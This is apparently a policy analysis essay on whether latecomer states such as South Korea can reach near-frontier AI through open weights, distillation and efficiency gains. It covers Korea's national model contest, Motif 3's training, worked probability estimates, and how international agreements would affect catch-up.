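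*K2-Think* (2025) claims "frontier performance" and says that the system matches or beats much larger models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, was well below the frontier. It scores 140.6 on the ECI, while GPT-5, released in the same week of August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's o1 had already passed 140.6 in December 2024. So even if K2 Think equalled gpt-oss-120b in every area, it would have been about nine months behind the frontier, and the paper makes its strongest claims only for mathematics.

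A nine-month lag would still count as near-frontier and would be remarkable for a 32-billion-parameter model. Improving on it by the same method would require a better base model from another developer.

### South Korea's contest and the meaning of "from scratch"

South Korea has tried to do without foreign weights. In June 2025, its government launched a contest to build a national model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams entered and received state support, including the use of chips. The government planned to eliminate teams in rounds until two remained.

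At the end of the first round in January 2026, the science ministry unexpectedly eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's dominant internet company. Naver Cloud had met the performance standard but failed the independence requirement. Its model used pretrained vision and audio encoders, which are separately trained parts that turn pictures and sounds into numbers a language model can process. Yoo's *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy* describes the encoders as linked to Chinese entities, and KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reports that Naver had directly used part of an Alibaba model. Officials held that this conflicted with building a system from scratch.

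The start-up Motif Technologies, which joined the contest later, reused much published Chinese design and some Chinese code. When the ministry eliminated Motif in August, it gave usability as the reason, not independence. In practice, the contest seems to allow borrowed designs and code but not borrowed weights.

That rule has some merit. A team that has never trained an encoder may be unable to make the next one. Engineers can read and rewrite a published design, but nobody can fully inspect a set of weights for hidden behaviour. But the rule does little to protect against being cut off, because no foreign company can take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded.

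The rule also had a drawback, because a small country that excludes its most experienced developer has few others to turn to. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that the ministry opened an extra place after the first round, and that neither of the eliminated companies wanted it. An industry insider told the newspaper that many companies saw limited returns for the risk.

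Yoo describes critics of the whole project who think that foundation models are becoming a commodity, and that by the time Korea has a fully sovereign one, the competition will have moved on to the tools and agents built on top. Yoo grants much of this but replies that a country without its own base models has to build under foreign licence terms and foreign priorities. Both views can be right. Independence may be worth pursuing, but it means giving up the cheapest of the three routes.

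### How Motif built its model

Motif's work shows which steps these routes let a laboratory skip when it refuses to use foreign weights. In August 2025 the company published the *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), on a model with 2.6 billion parameters. A year later it had a model with 314 billion. The larger model's download page, Motif Technologies' *Motif 3*, describes it as a "fully in-house, proprietary design". The company's technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), gives a more interesting account.

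Motif avoided most of the search for a design by drawing on other people's research. It took a compressed way of storing earlier text and the method of predicting several tokens at once from DeepSeek. It copied a feature of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next for the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. It also tried several free code libraries for the 8-bit arithmetic in the model's experts and found DeepSeek's the fastest.

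Motif also developed its own attention mechanism, which calculates two patterns of attention and subtracts one from the other to cancel out whatever both pick up by mistake. In tests on models with about 10 billion parameters, it reached the same error as DeepSeek's version with 9.2% fewer training tokens, an efficiency gain of 1.1x. That is respectable for one invention, but common estimates put the whole field's progress at 3x a year or more, so most of Motif's efficiency must have come from elsewhere.

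Motif had to modify published techniques to make them work in its model. The design it used to link layers can amplify a signal by up to a factor of two at each pass. Over the model's 53 layers, this produced a growing number of extreme values, so Motif gradually lowered the maximum from two to one during pretraining. Another technique keeps attention scores from growing too large by shrinking the weights that produce them. In Motif's preliminary experiments, it shrank one shared set of weights faster than training could restore them, until they were close to zero. The engineers found the cause and changed how the technique divided the correction among the weights. A newcomer using published methods still needs people who can find such faults and enough chips for trial runs.

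Pretraining remained in full. Motif 3 uses 13.2 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 13.2 × 10⁹ × 12.5 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁴ operations

This is under a third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute and a tenth of V4-Pro's. It is only slightly more than Meta used in 2023 for Llama 2-70B, a far weaker model. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, puts the government's chip support at around 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026. If Motif had that many to itself, it could have finished the run in about 37 days at the chip speed assumed above, and B200s should be faster. With a quarter of them, it would have needed up to five months.

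Motif also had to assemble the training text, which included extra Korean, legal and financial material and some synthetic questions and answers. A model trained from scratch can therefore still learn from text that another model wrote, and the term "from scratch" doesn't specify whose model that was.

After pretraining, Motif fine-tuned a trial version to see where it failed, prepared examples aimed at those failures, and then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it again. It used reinforcement learning, with automatic checkers in 13 fields, to turn copies of the result into six specialists, and fine-tuned a seventh copy for software engineering. Finally, all seven acted as teachers for a single student model, grading its attempts. This distillation combined their skills in one model, but it did not spare Motif the expense of training a teacher, because Motif had to train all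 seven itself.

### What the Korean scores show

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to the ministry, that placed it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the other three finalists scored 37, 35 and 31. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which has more than twice as many parameters as Motif 3, scored lowest.

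The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and ordinary users' ratings for 25. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the contest's scoring. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the companies beforehand and that the project was about practical use as well as performance. That aim is reasonable for a public service, but it was odd for a country trying to reach the frontier to eliminate the model that had come closest.

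LG then spent eight weeks training its model further. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports LG's claim that overall performance on 24 benchmarks rose by more than 70%, to about the level of two Chinese open-weight models. 이 (2026) is more cautious in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. LG ran the tests itself, the comparison used a lightweight DeepSeek model, and LG's model scored below GLM-5.3 on three of the four published tests. LG's model now supports two languages, down from ten. Its score on one office automation test rose from 16.9 to 74.6. Such a large rise in eight weeks suggests that the earlier model had hardly been trained on such tasks, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement.

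The government has made a bold claim as well. Its science minister told the cabinet that AI for Everyone had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). IT之家, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, compares this with the Artificial Analysis scores of December 2:

- Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, scored 66.
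- Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released the day before, scored 38.
- Upstage's Solar Pro 4, the best of the Korean models listed, scored 14.
- KT, SK Telecom and LG had models at 11, 9 and 8.

The firm had changed its index since August, so these numbers don't show that Korean models got worse. Motif 3 is missing from the new list. A model that scores 14 doesn't necessarily have a fifth of the ability of one that scores 66. The minister was talking about whole services, which can include tools and some foreign models, but he would need to explain what he measured. An industry source quoted in the same report asks for the comparison models, the method and the share of foreign models used.

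The comparison with Ergo is more informative than the one with Claude, because any state with a suitable server could have downloaded Ergo on December 1 and had a model that scored far above the listed Korean ones on this index.

South Korea now plans a second, larger programme. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, mostly in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and participating companies must match that investment with private money (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Even at the speed assumed for today's chips, 10,000 of them would repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about four weeks, so the hardware fits the aim. But the programme starts in March 2027 (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*), when V4-Pro will be almost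 a year old. The government's share is also under 1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier laboratory would cost.

### Does China's record carry over?

Mistral's scores put it about as close to the frontier in 2024 as the Chinese laboratories were, which suggests that China was not unique. Mistral is based in France, a much smaller country that had no chip controls to work around. China stands out for keeping pace, helped by having several strong developers while France depended on one.

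The cases also suggest that access to chips is not enough. France and South Korea could both buy chips that DeepSeek couldn't, and neither has clearly done better. But South Korea's contest used a small number of chips, so its results are weak evidence of what the country could do with 10,000.

Some latecomer states build models for goals other than matching the frontier, so a low score isn't always a failure to catch up. The full title of the report on Switzerland's Apertus models (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "open and compliant" and intended for "global language environments". Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre produced them, and a test of English-language coding would not measure most of what they were trying to do. South Korea's contest also rewarded independence and usability, which sometimes meant lower performance.

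None of these projects used every available means to approach the frontier. K2 Think started from foreign weights but was small and concentrated on mathematics. South Korea's teams had to pretrain their own models even though better ones were free to download. No rich latecomer is yet known to have started from the best open weights, distilled from the strongest teachers it could reach and put thousands of current chips into further training. These states' record is therefore a poor guide to the most that the three routes can deliver.

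The published record may also overstate how well latecomers do in general, because projects that produce a respectable model publish a report and attract attention, while those that fail tend to disappear. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves very few other cases to learn from. Those few come from unusually well-placed countries. South Korea, for example, has large technology companies, experienced engineers and access to Nvidia's newest chips. Most latecomers would start with much less.

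## Do these routes make low success estimates unreliable?

An estimate of a state's chances can be unreliable because it is biased, imprecise or unstable. It is biased if estimates made in the same way are too low, or too high, on average. If a forecaster gives each of 100 states a 2% chance and 16 succeed, the estimates were biased low. An estimate is imprecise if the evidence fits a wide range of values, so that 3% and 25% are about equally defensible. It is unstable if it depends on decisions other people have yet to make and could later reverse.

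These faults can occur separately. Suppose a foreign government will toss a fair coin tomorrow to decide whether to sell chips to a state that is certain to succeed with them and certain to fail without them. The state's chance of success today is exactly 50%. That estimate is neither biased nor imprecise, but it is unstable, because by tomorrow evening the chance will be 0% or 100%. More research, which can narrow an imprecise estimate, would not make this one more stable.

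### The argument for higher estimates

The argument that low estimates are too low has five premises:

1. People who give low estimates assume that a state must supply its own chips, data, staff and money.
2. Open weights, distillation and algorithmic efficiency reduce how much of these a state needs.
3. The state is able to use these routes.
4. The routes will stay open for long enough.
5. Success means producing a near-frontier model, not leading.

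The pessimists may not have overlooked anything. Leicht's budget for a frontier laboratory includes $3 billion for access to foreign coding agents, and oiip's bleak judgement concerns independent access to every layer of the technology. Both assessed whether a state could build leading AI without depending on others, and downloading a model does little to change the answer. A low estimate for independent development becomes biased when someone uses it as the chance of producing a near-frontier model by any means.

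The routes do cut a state's needs, but the savings may come in a stage that uses little of the total compute. Qian, a research scholar at the policy institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Pretraining's share fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Many of the published efficiency gains are for pretraining. If a state divided its compute as the leaders do, cutting pretraining compute to a third would save less than 5% of the total. Distillation, which can replace much of the post-training, becomes more valuable as post-training takes a larger share, but it is also the route that closed providers are working hardest to block.

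It is more doubtful whether an ordinary state can use these routes. Strong open-weight models and published methods have been available to almost everyone for years, but very few states have produced a near-frontier model. Running one for the public is also hard. NDTV reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers less than two days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had nearly filled its computing capacity. Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs told NDTV that serving millions of users reliably is now harder than building a capable model.

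But Moonshot was serving customers worldwide, and few states have made a serious attempt. A state may also need fewer staff than the leading laboratories employ. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian. However, DeepSeek's staff were experienced, and a country with no such laboratory can't hire people like them quickly. An estimate as high as 30% therefore makes sense only for a state with money, chips and experienced engineers, such as South Korea. For most countries, the estimate for producing a near-frontier model should be much lower, even with every route open, although many of them could run one.

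The weakest premise is that the routes will stay open. Within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic announced stronger safeguards against distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export licences for model weights, and the United States restricted chip rentals. None of these measures closed a route completely. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Weights that are already public will stay public. A partial closure therefore seems more likely than a total one. Older models would still be available, but the best teacher models would be harder to access and some new methods would be kept secret.

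The last premise is a choice about what the state wants, so evidence can't settle it. Hindustan Times quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he is right, a near-frontier model is worth little, and the relevant estimate is the chance of leading. But a ministry that wants AI to answer letters and check tax returns would still value a near-frontier model.

### A worked estimate

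Suppose a well-placed state has a 2% chance of producing a near-frontier model without the routes and a 30% chance with them. Let q be the probability that the routes stay open. Then

p = q × 30% + (1 − q) × 2%

If q is 0.5, p is 16%. All three inputs are made up, but the way they combine shows how each fault arises.

The same calculation works for the state's chance of leading. The routes add little to this chance, because a downloaded or distilled model starts months behind and the leaders can also use any published method. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, although China has used all three routes in that time with far more chips and engineers than any other latecomer. So suppose the state's chance of leading is 0.5% without the routes and 1% with them.

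| Probability that the routes stay open | Chance of producing a near-frontier model | Chance of leading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.75% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.95% |

A forecaster who says 2% for a near-frontier model has in effect set q to zero. If q is really 0.5, this bias makes the forecast eight times too low. A forecaster who includes the routes but knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.9 has an imprecise estimate, with p anywhere from 5% to 27%. The 30% is also uncertain. If it could be anything from 10% to 50%, the range for p widens to 3–45%.

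The instability is different because even perfect information would not remove it. On these assumptions, the state's chance of success will be 30% if governments and companies keep the routes open and 2% if they don't, and a later decision could change it again. It will never settle at 16%, so compensation based on that figure would be too high or too low. Negotiators could avoid this by tying the payment to something they can observe, such as whether developers are still releasing leading weights.

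The estimate swings less if the routes can close partially. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everything stays open, a 30% chance of a partial closure that leaves the state with a 10% chance of success, and a 20% chance of complete closure. The estimate is then about 18%, close to the original, but it is less likely to fall back to 2%.

These routes at most double the estimated chance that a latecomer will lead, and it stays under 1%. The claim that a latecomer has almost no chance of leading is therefore fairly reliable, whatever happens to open weights and distillation.

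Closing one of these routes would also lower many states' chances at the same time. The American chip rule of November 2026 introduced licensing requirements for five more countries at once. The Business Times, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four of them in South-East Asia.

Suppose ten states each have a 16% chance. If their chances were independent, the probability that none of them succeeded would be 0.84¹⁰, or 17%. But if all ten depend on the same routes, there is a 50% chance that each has a 30% chance and a 50% chance that each has only 2%:

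0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 42%

The expected number of successes is 1.6 either way, but shared routes make it much more likely that no state succeeds, and also more likely that several succeed at about the same time. A country planning to buy off potential competitors one by one should therefore expect to need either very few deals or many.

### What a state really gives up

The formula p × V makes the sacrifice look too large, because it counts the whole value of success. A state that doesn't build its own model can often download someone else's, so it gives up only the improvement over what it would have anyway:

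value given up = p × (V − F)

F is the value of the state's fallback. Suppose a downloaded model is worth 60 to the state and its own near-frontier model would be worth 65, because it would handle the national language better and make the state less dependent on foreigners. With a 16% chance of success, the state gives up 0.16 × 5, or 0.8. The uncorrected formula gives 0.16 × 65, or 10.4, which is thirteen times as much.

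A state that abandons the project gives up even less once the resources it saves are counted. If the project would use up resources worth 3, the state comes out 2.2 ahead by stopping, so it should stop even without an agreement that pays it to.

Open routes raise both p and F, so multiplying one average by another gives the wrong answer. Suppose that if the routes close, the state is left with an ageing model worth 20. Its own model would then be a much bigger improvement, but it would have only a 2% chance of building one:

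| | p | V − F | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes open | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Routes closed | 2% | 45 | 0.9 |

If the two cases are equally likely, the chance of success times the improvement averages 1.2. Multiplying the average chance of 16% by the average improvement of 25 instead gives 4, more than three times the correct figure. Open weights make success more likely but also less valuable, so a higher chance of success doesn't always entitle a state to much more compensation.

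These results depend on the state valuing its own model only slightly more than a downloaded one. If it wants a model for its armed forces and doesn't trust foreign weights, its own model might be worth 200. It would then give up 0.16 × 140, or 22.4, and the accuracy of p would matter a great deal. Leading could also be worth so much that even a tiny chance of it matters. If leading is worth 1,000, a 0.75% chance of it is worth about 7 more than the fallback.

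The formula also assumes that a state that signs keeps its fallback, but an agreement might restrict downloaded models too. The general version is

value given up = p × V + (1 − p) × F − S

where F is now what the state would have if it refused to sign and failed to build its own model, and S is what it has if it signs. Suppose a downloaded model is worth 45 to a state that may run it but not modify it, and nothing to a state that may not use it at all.

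| What signatories may do with downloaded models | Given up if p is 2% | If p is 16% | If p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and modify them | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Use them unmodified | 15.1 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Neither | 60.1 | 60.8 | 61.5 |

Changing p from 2% to 30% moves the result by only 1.4 in every row, while changing the rules on downloaded models moves it by 15 or 60. On these numbers, a state should bargain much harder over what it may do with existing models than over estimates of its chances of success.

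A complete ban on use would be hard to enforce, because a few servers can run a large model. A state that cheated would keep part of its fallback, but it could hardly use a banned model in public services.

Refusing to sign can itself leave a state worse off. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, only parties could carry out some AI activities, and only under international supervision. Only parties could own or operate chips that might otherwise lead to superintelligence. They would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop such development elsewhere. The p in the formula should therefore be the state's chance of success after it has refused and others have signed. Under this draft that chance could be close to zero, and F would also fall if the state lost the chips it needed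 to run a downloaded model.

The terms for the leaders matter as much. Aarne and Petrie consider a bargain in which lagging states let the leaders continue if they don't develop technologies that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. They warn that by the time unforeseen technologies arrive, the lagging states could be at a massive technological and economic disadvantage. A downloaded model worth 60 today may be worth much less to a state whose neighbours have something far better, but it keeps more of its value if an agreement stops everyone.

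### What an agreement would do to the routes

A limit on the leaders would also change what followers can copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that prohibits training runs above a compute threshold, monitors large clusters of chips and restricts research that would undermine the threshold. States could still run existing models, because Barnett doesn't regard them as catastrophically dangerous.

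Under that regime, the best model anyone could download or learn from would soon stop improving. Hindustan Times compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. By that analogy, Chinese laboratories would slow down if American ones did.

*Agreements Have a Clock* has a formula for this. The follower's rate of progress is

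own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

where δ is the speed at which the leader's knowledge spreads. The second term covers everything the follower picks up from the leader. It shrinks as the follower catches up, and it is zero once the two are level.

In a simple example with made-up numbers, the leader improves by 1.25 points a month on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the follower's own research adds 0.5 points a month, and the spread of the leader's advances closes 10% of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles at 7.5 points, because at that size the follower also improves by 1.25 points a month. The follower is then six months behind.

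If the leader halts, the follower needs about nine months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap shrinks. It would need fifteen months if it relied only on its own research. If it only copied, it would halve the gap in about seven months but never quite close it. Copying therefore speeds up early progress, but the follower needs its own research to pass a leader that has stopped.

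A halt that binds only the leader would therefore be short-lived. *Agreements Have a Clock* defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could stop and still be ahead. A latecomer that progresses almost entirely by copying would threaten that lead much less than one with strong research of its own, even if both were equally far behind when the halt began.

Algorithmic efficiency could continue to improve after a halt. If an agreement limited training runs to a hundredth of the compute used for today's best model, a permitted run could match that model after 4.2 years if efficiency improved 3x a year, or after 1.1 years at 60x a year, the fastest rate Barnett cites. He concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need some restrictions on research. He rates continued algorithmic progress as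 "almost impossible" to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method.

The 60x rate depended on ever larger experiments and ever better teacher models, which such an agreement would end, so progress under it would probably be slower. A rate nearer 3x seems more plausible, and research restrictions might reduce it further. But even slow gains would add up if the agreement lasted a decade.

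The limit would also help latecomers because it would apply to the leaders' new training runs. If it were 10²⁴ operations, 500 chips could train the largest permitted model in about two months, at the chip speed assumed earlier. A state with a modest data centre could then train new models as large as anyone else's. But the leaders would still have the stronger models they had trained before the limit, and could use them as teachers. Whether others could use them too would depend on the agreement and the models' owners.

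New open-weight releases might stop. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, and warns that such a model may be impossible to contain after its release. A regime that acted on this warning would restrict the release of strong models' weights and might restrict fine-tuning too. States that expect such rules have a reason to download every leading model before they sign. Barnett warns that they might also stockpile chips.

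After a halt, the usual measure of lag, in months, would become misleading. A follower that was five months behind on the day of the halt, and then made no progress for a year, would be seventeen months behind. It would no longer count as near-frontier, although the capability gap between the two sides wouldn't have changed. The capability gap would be the better measure for as long as the agreement lasted.

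Leading states have to estimate these effects before they sign an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that signatories' incentives may be very sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next one. A follower close behind may see a halt as its best chance to catch up, and the leader may refuse a halt for the same reason.

### How past judgements have turned out

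At an event in Delhi in 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about Indian start-ups. Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT* reports that he asked what a team of three very smart engineers with $10 million each could build. According to DailyAI, Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He also told them to try anyway. The question was about a small team with a limited budget, but people have often repeated the answer as a verdict on India. Pradhan reports in SightsIn Plus that Altman later wrote that people had taken his answer out of context, and that he really did think competing with OpenAI on $10 million was not going to work.

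Altman's narrow claim has held up fairly well. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered only one training run, by a much larger team with years of practice. But by 2026, three engineers with $10 million could download a near-frontier model and fine-tune it, so anyone who took his remark to mean that a small team could never have one would have been wrong. Storyboard18 reported that when Altman returned to India in February 2025, he still thought staying at the frontier of pretrained models was expensive, but its headline has him calling low-cost language models "now doable".

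China's progress may be a clearer case of underestimation. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as having gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind. It is hard to tell how wrong the earlier view was, because Epoch AI's longest measured lag since 2023 is only 14 months. But China's progress did surprise people. Even Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), written by someone who follows these models closely, expresses some disbelief that American companies can't pull away despite such a large lead in resources.

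In July 2026, the error went the other way. CAISI had judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, and then Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) was more cautious, reporting that the gap was much smaller than people had thought and might be narrowing. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

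That was roughly true on one measure. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up well over half of that index's weight. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaling01's preliminary score for K3 was 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3 did particularly badly on hard mathematics, where it scored below a seven-month-old American model.

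Those figures measure how long ago the leaders reached K3's level. scaling01 separately estimated how long followers would take to reach the leaders' present level, which is what a state trying to catch up needs to know. If recent trends continued, Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.5 to 9 months after its April release. Both estimates rely on a K3 score calculated from incomplete results. But the difference between five months and nearly nine is about what we would expect if followers need longer to reach the frontier than their measured lag suggests.

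The boldest forecast, a straightforward extrapolation, came from Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured. He told NDTV, which was reporting on UK AISI's cyber study, that what had taken ten months now took four, and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". His comparison uses the top of the study's range for 2025 (six to ten months) and the bottom of its range for July 2026 (four to seven). The midpoints fell from eight months to five and a half, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one, and it applies only to cyber skills.

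By late November, news outlets were reporting that Chinese models were delayed and scored well below the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had clearly not vanished, but the warnings that it will reach nine months are also forecasts, made soon after bad news, and could be as wrong as July's. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at a competitive standard. If they can, the new American rule will matter less than people thought in November.

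These judgements seem to follow the latest release too closely. A follower's lag is shortest when it launches a model, so the headlines swing more than the underlying trend. Someone who ignored the headlines and assumed Epoch AI's long-run average lag of seven months would have been within about three months of most of the broad measurements made in 2026. Qian adds that people exaggerate China's position because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the overall situation.

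Hardly any of these judgements came with a clear test. *State of AI's Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* is an exception, predicting that a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major, broad leaderboard, with wins on narrow tasks not counted. K3 didn't meet that standard because it came first on a ranking for front-end coding but third on the Artificial Analysis index. Low estimates for other latecomer states rarely include a probability, a date and a definition of success. Until more of them do, nobody can count how often they have been too low.
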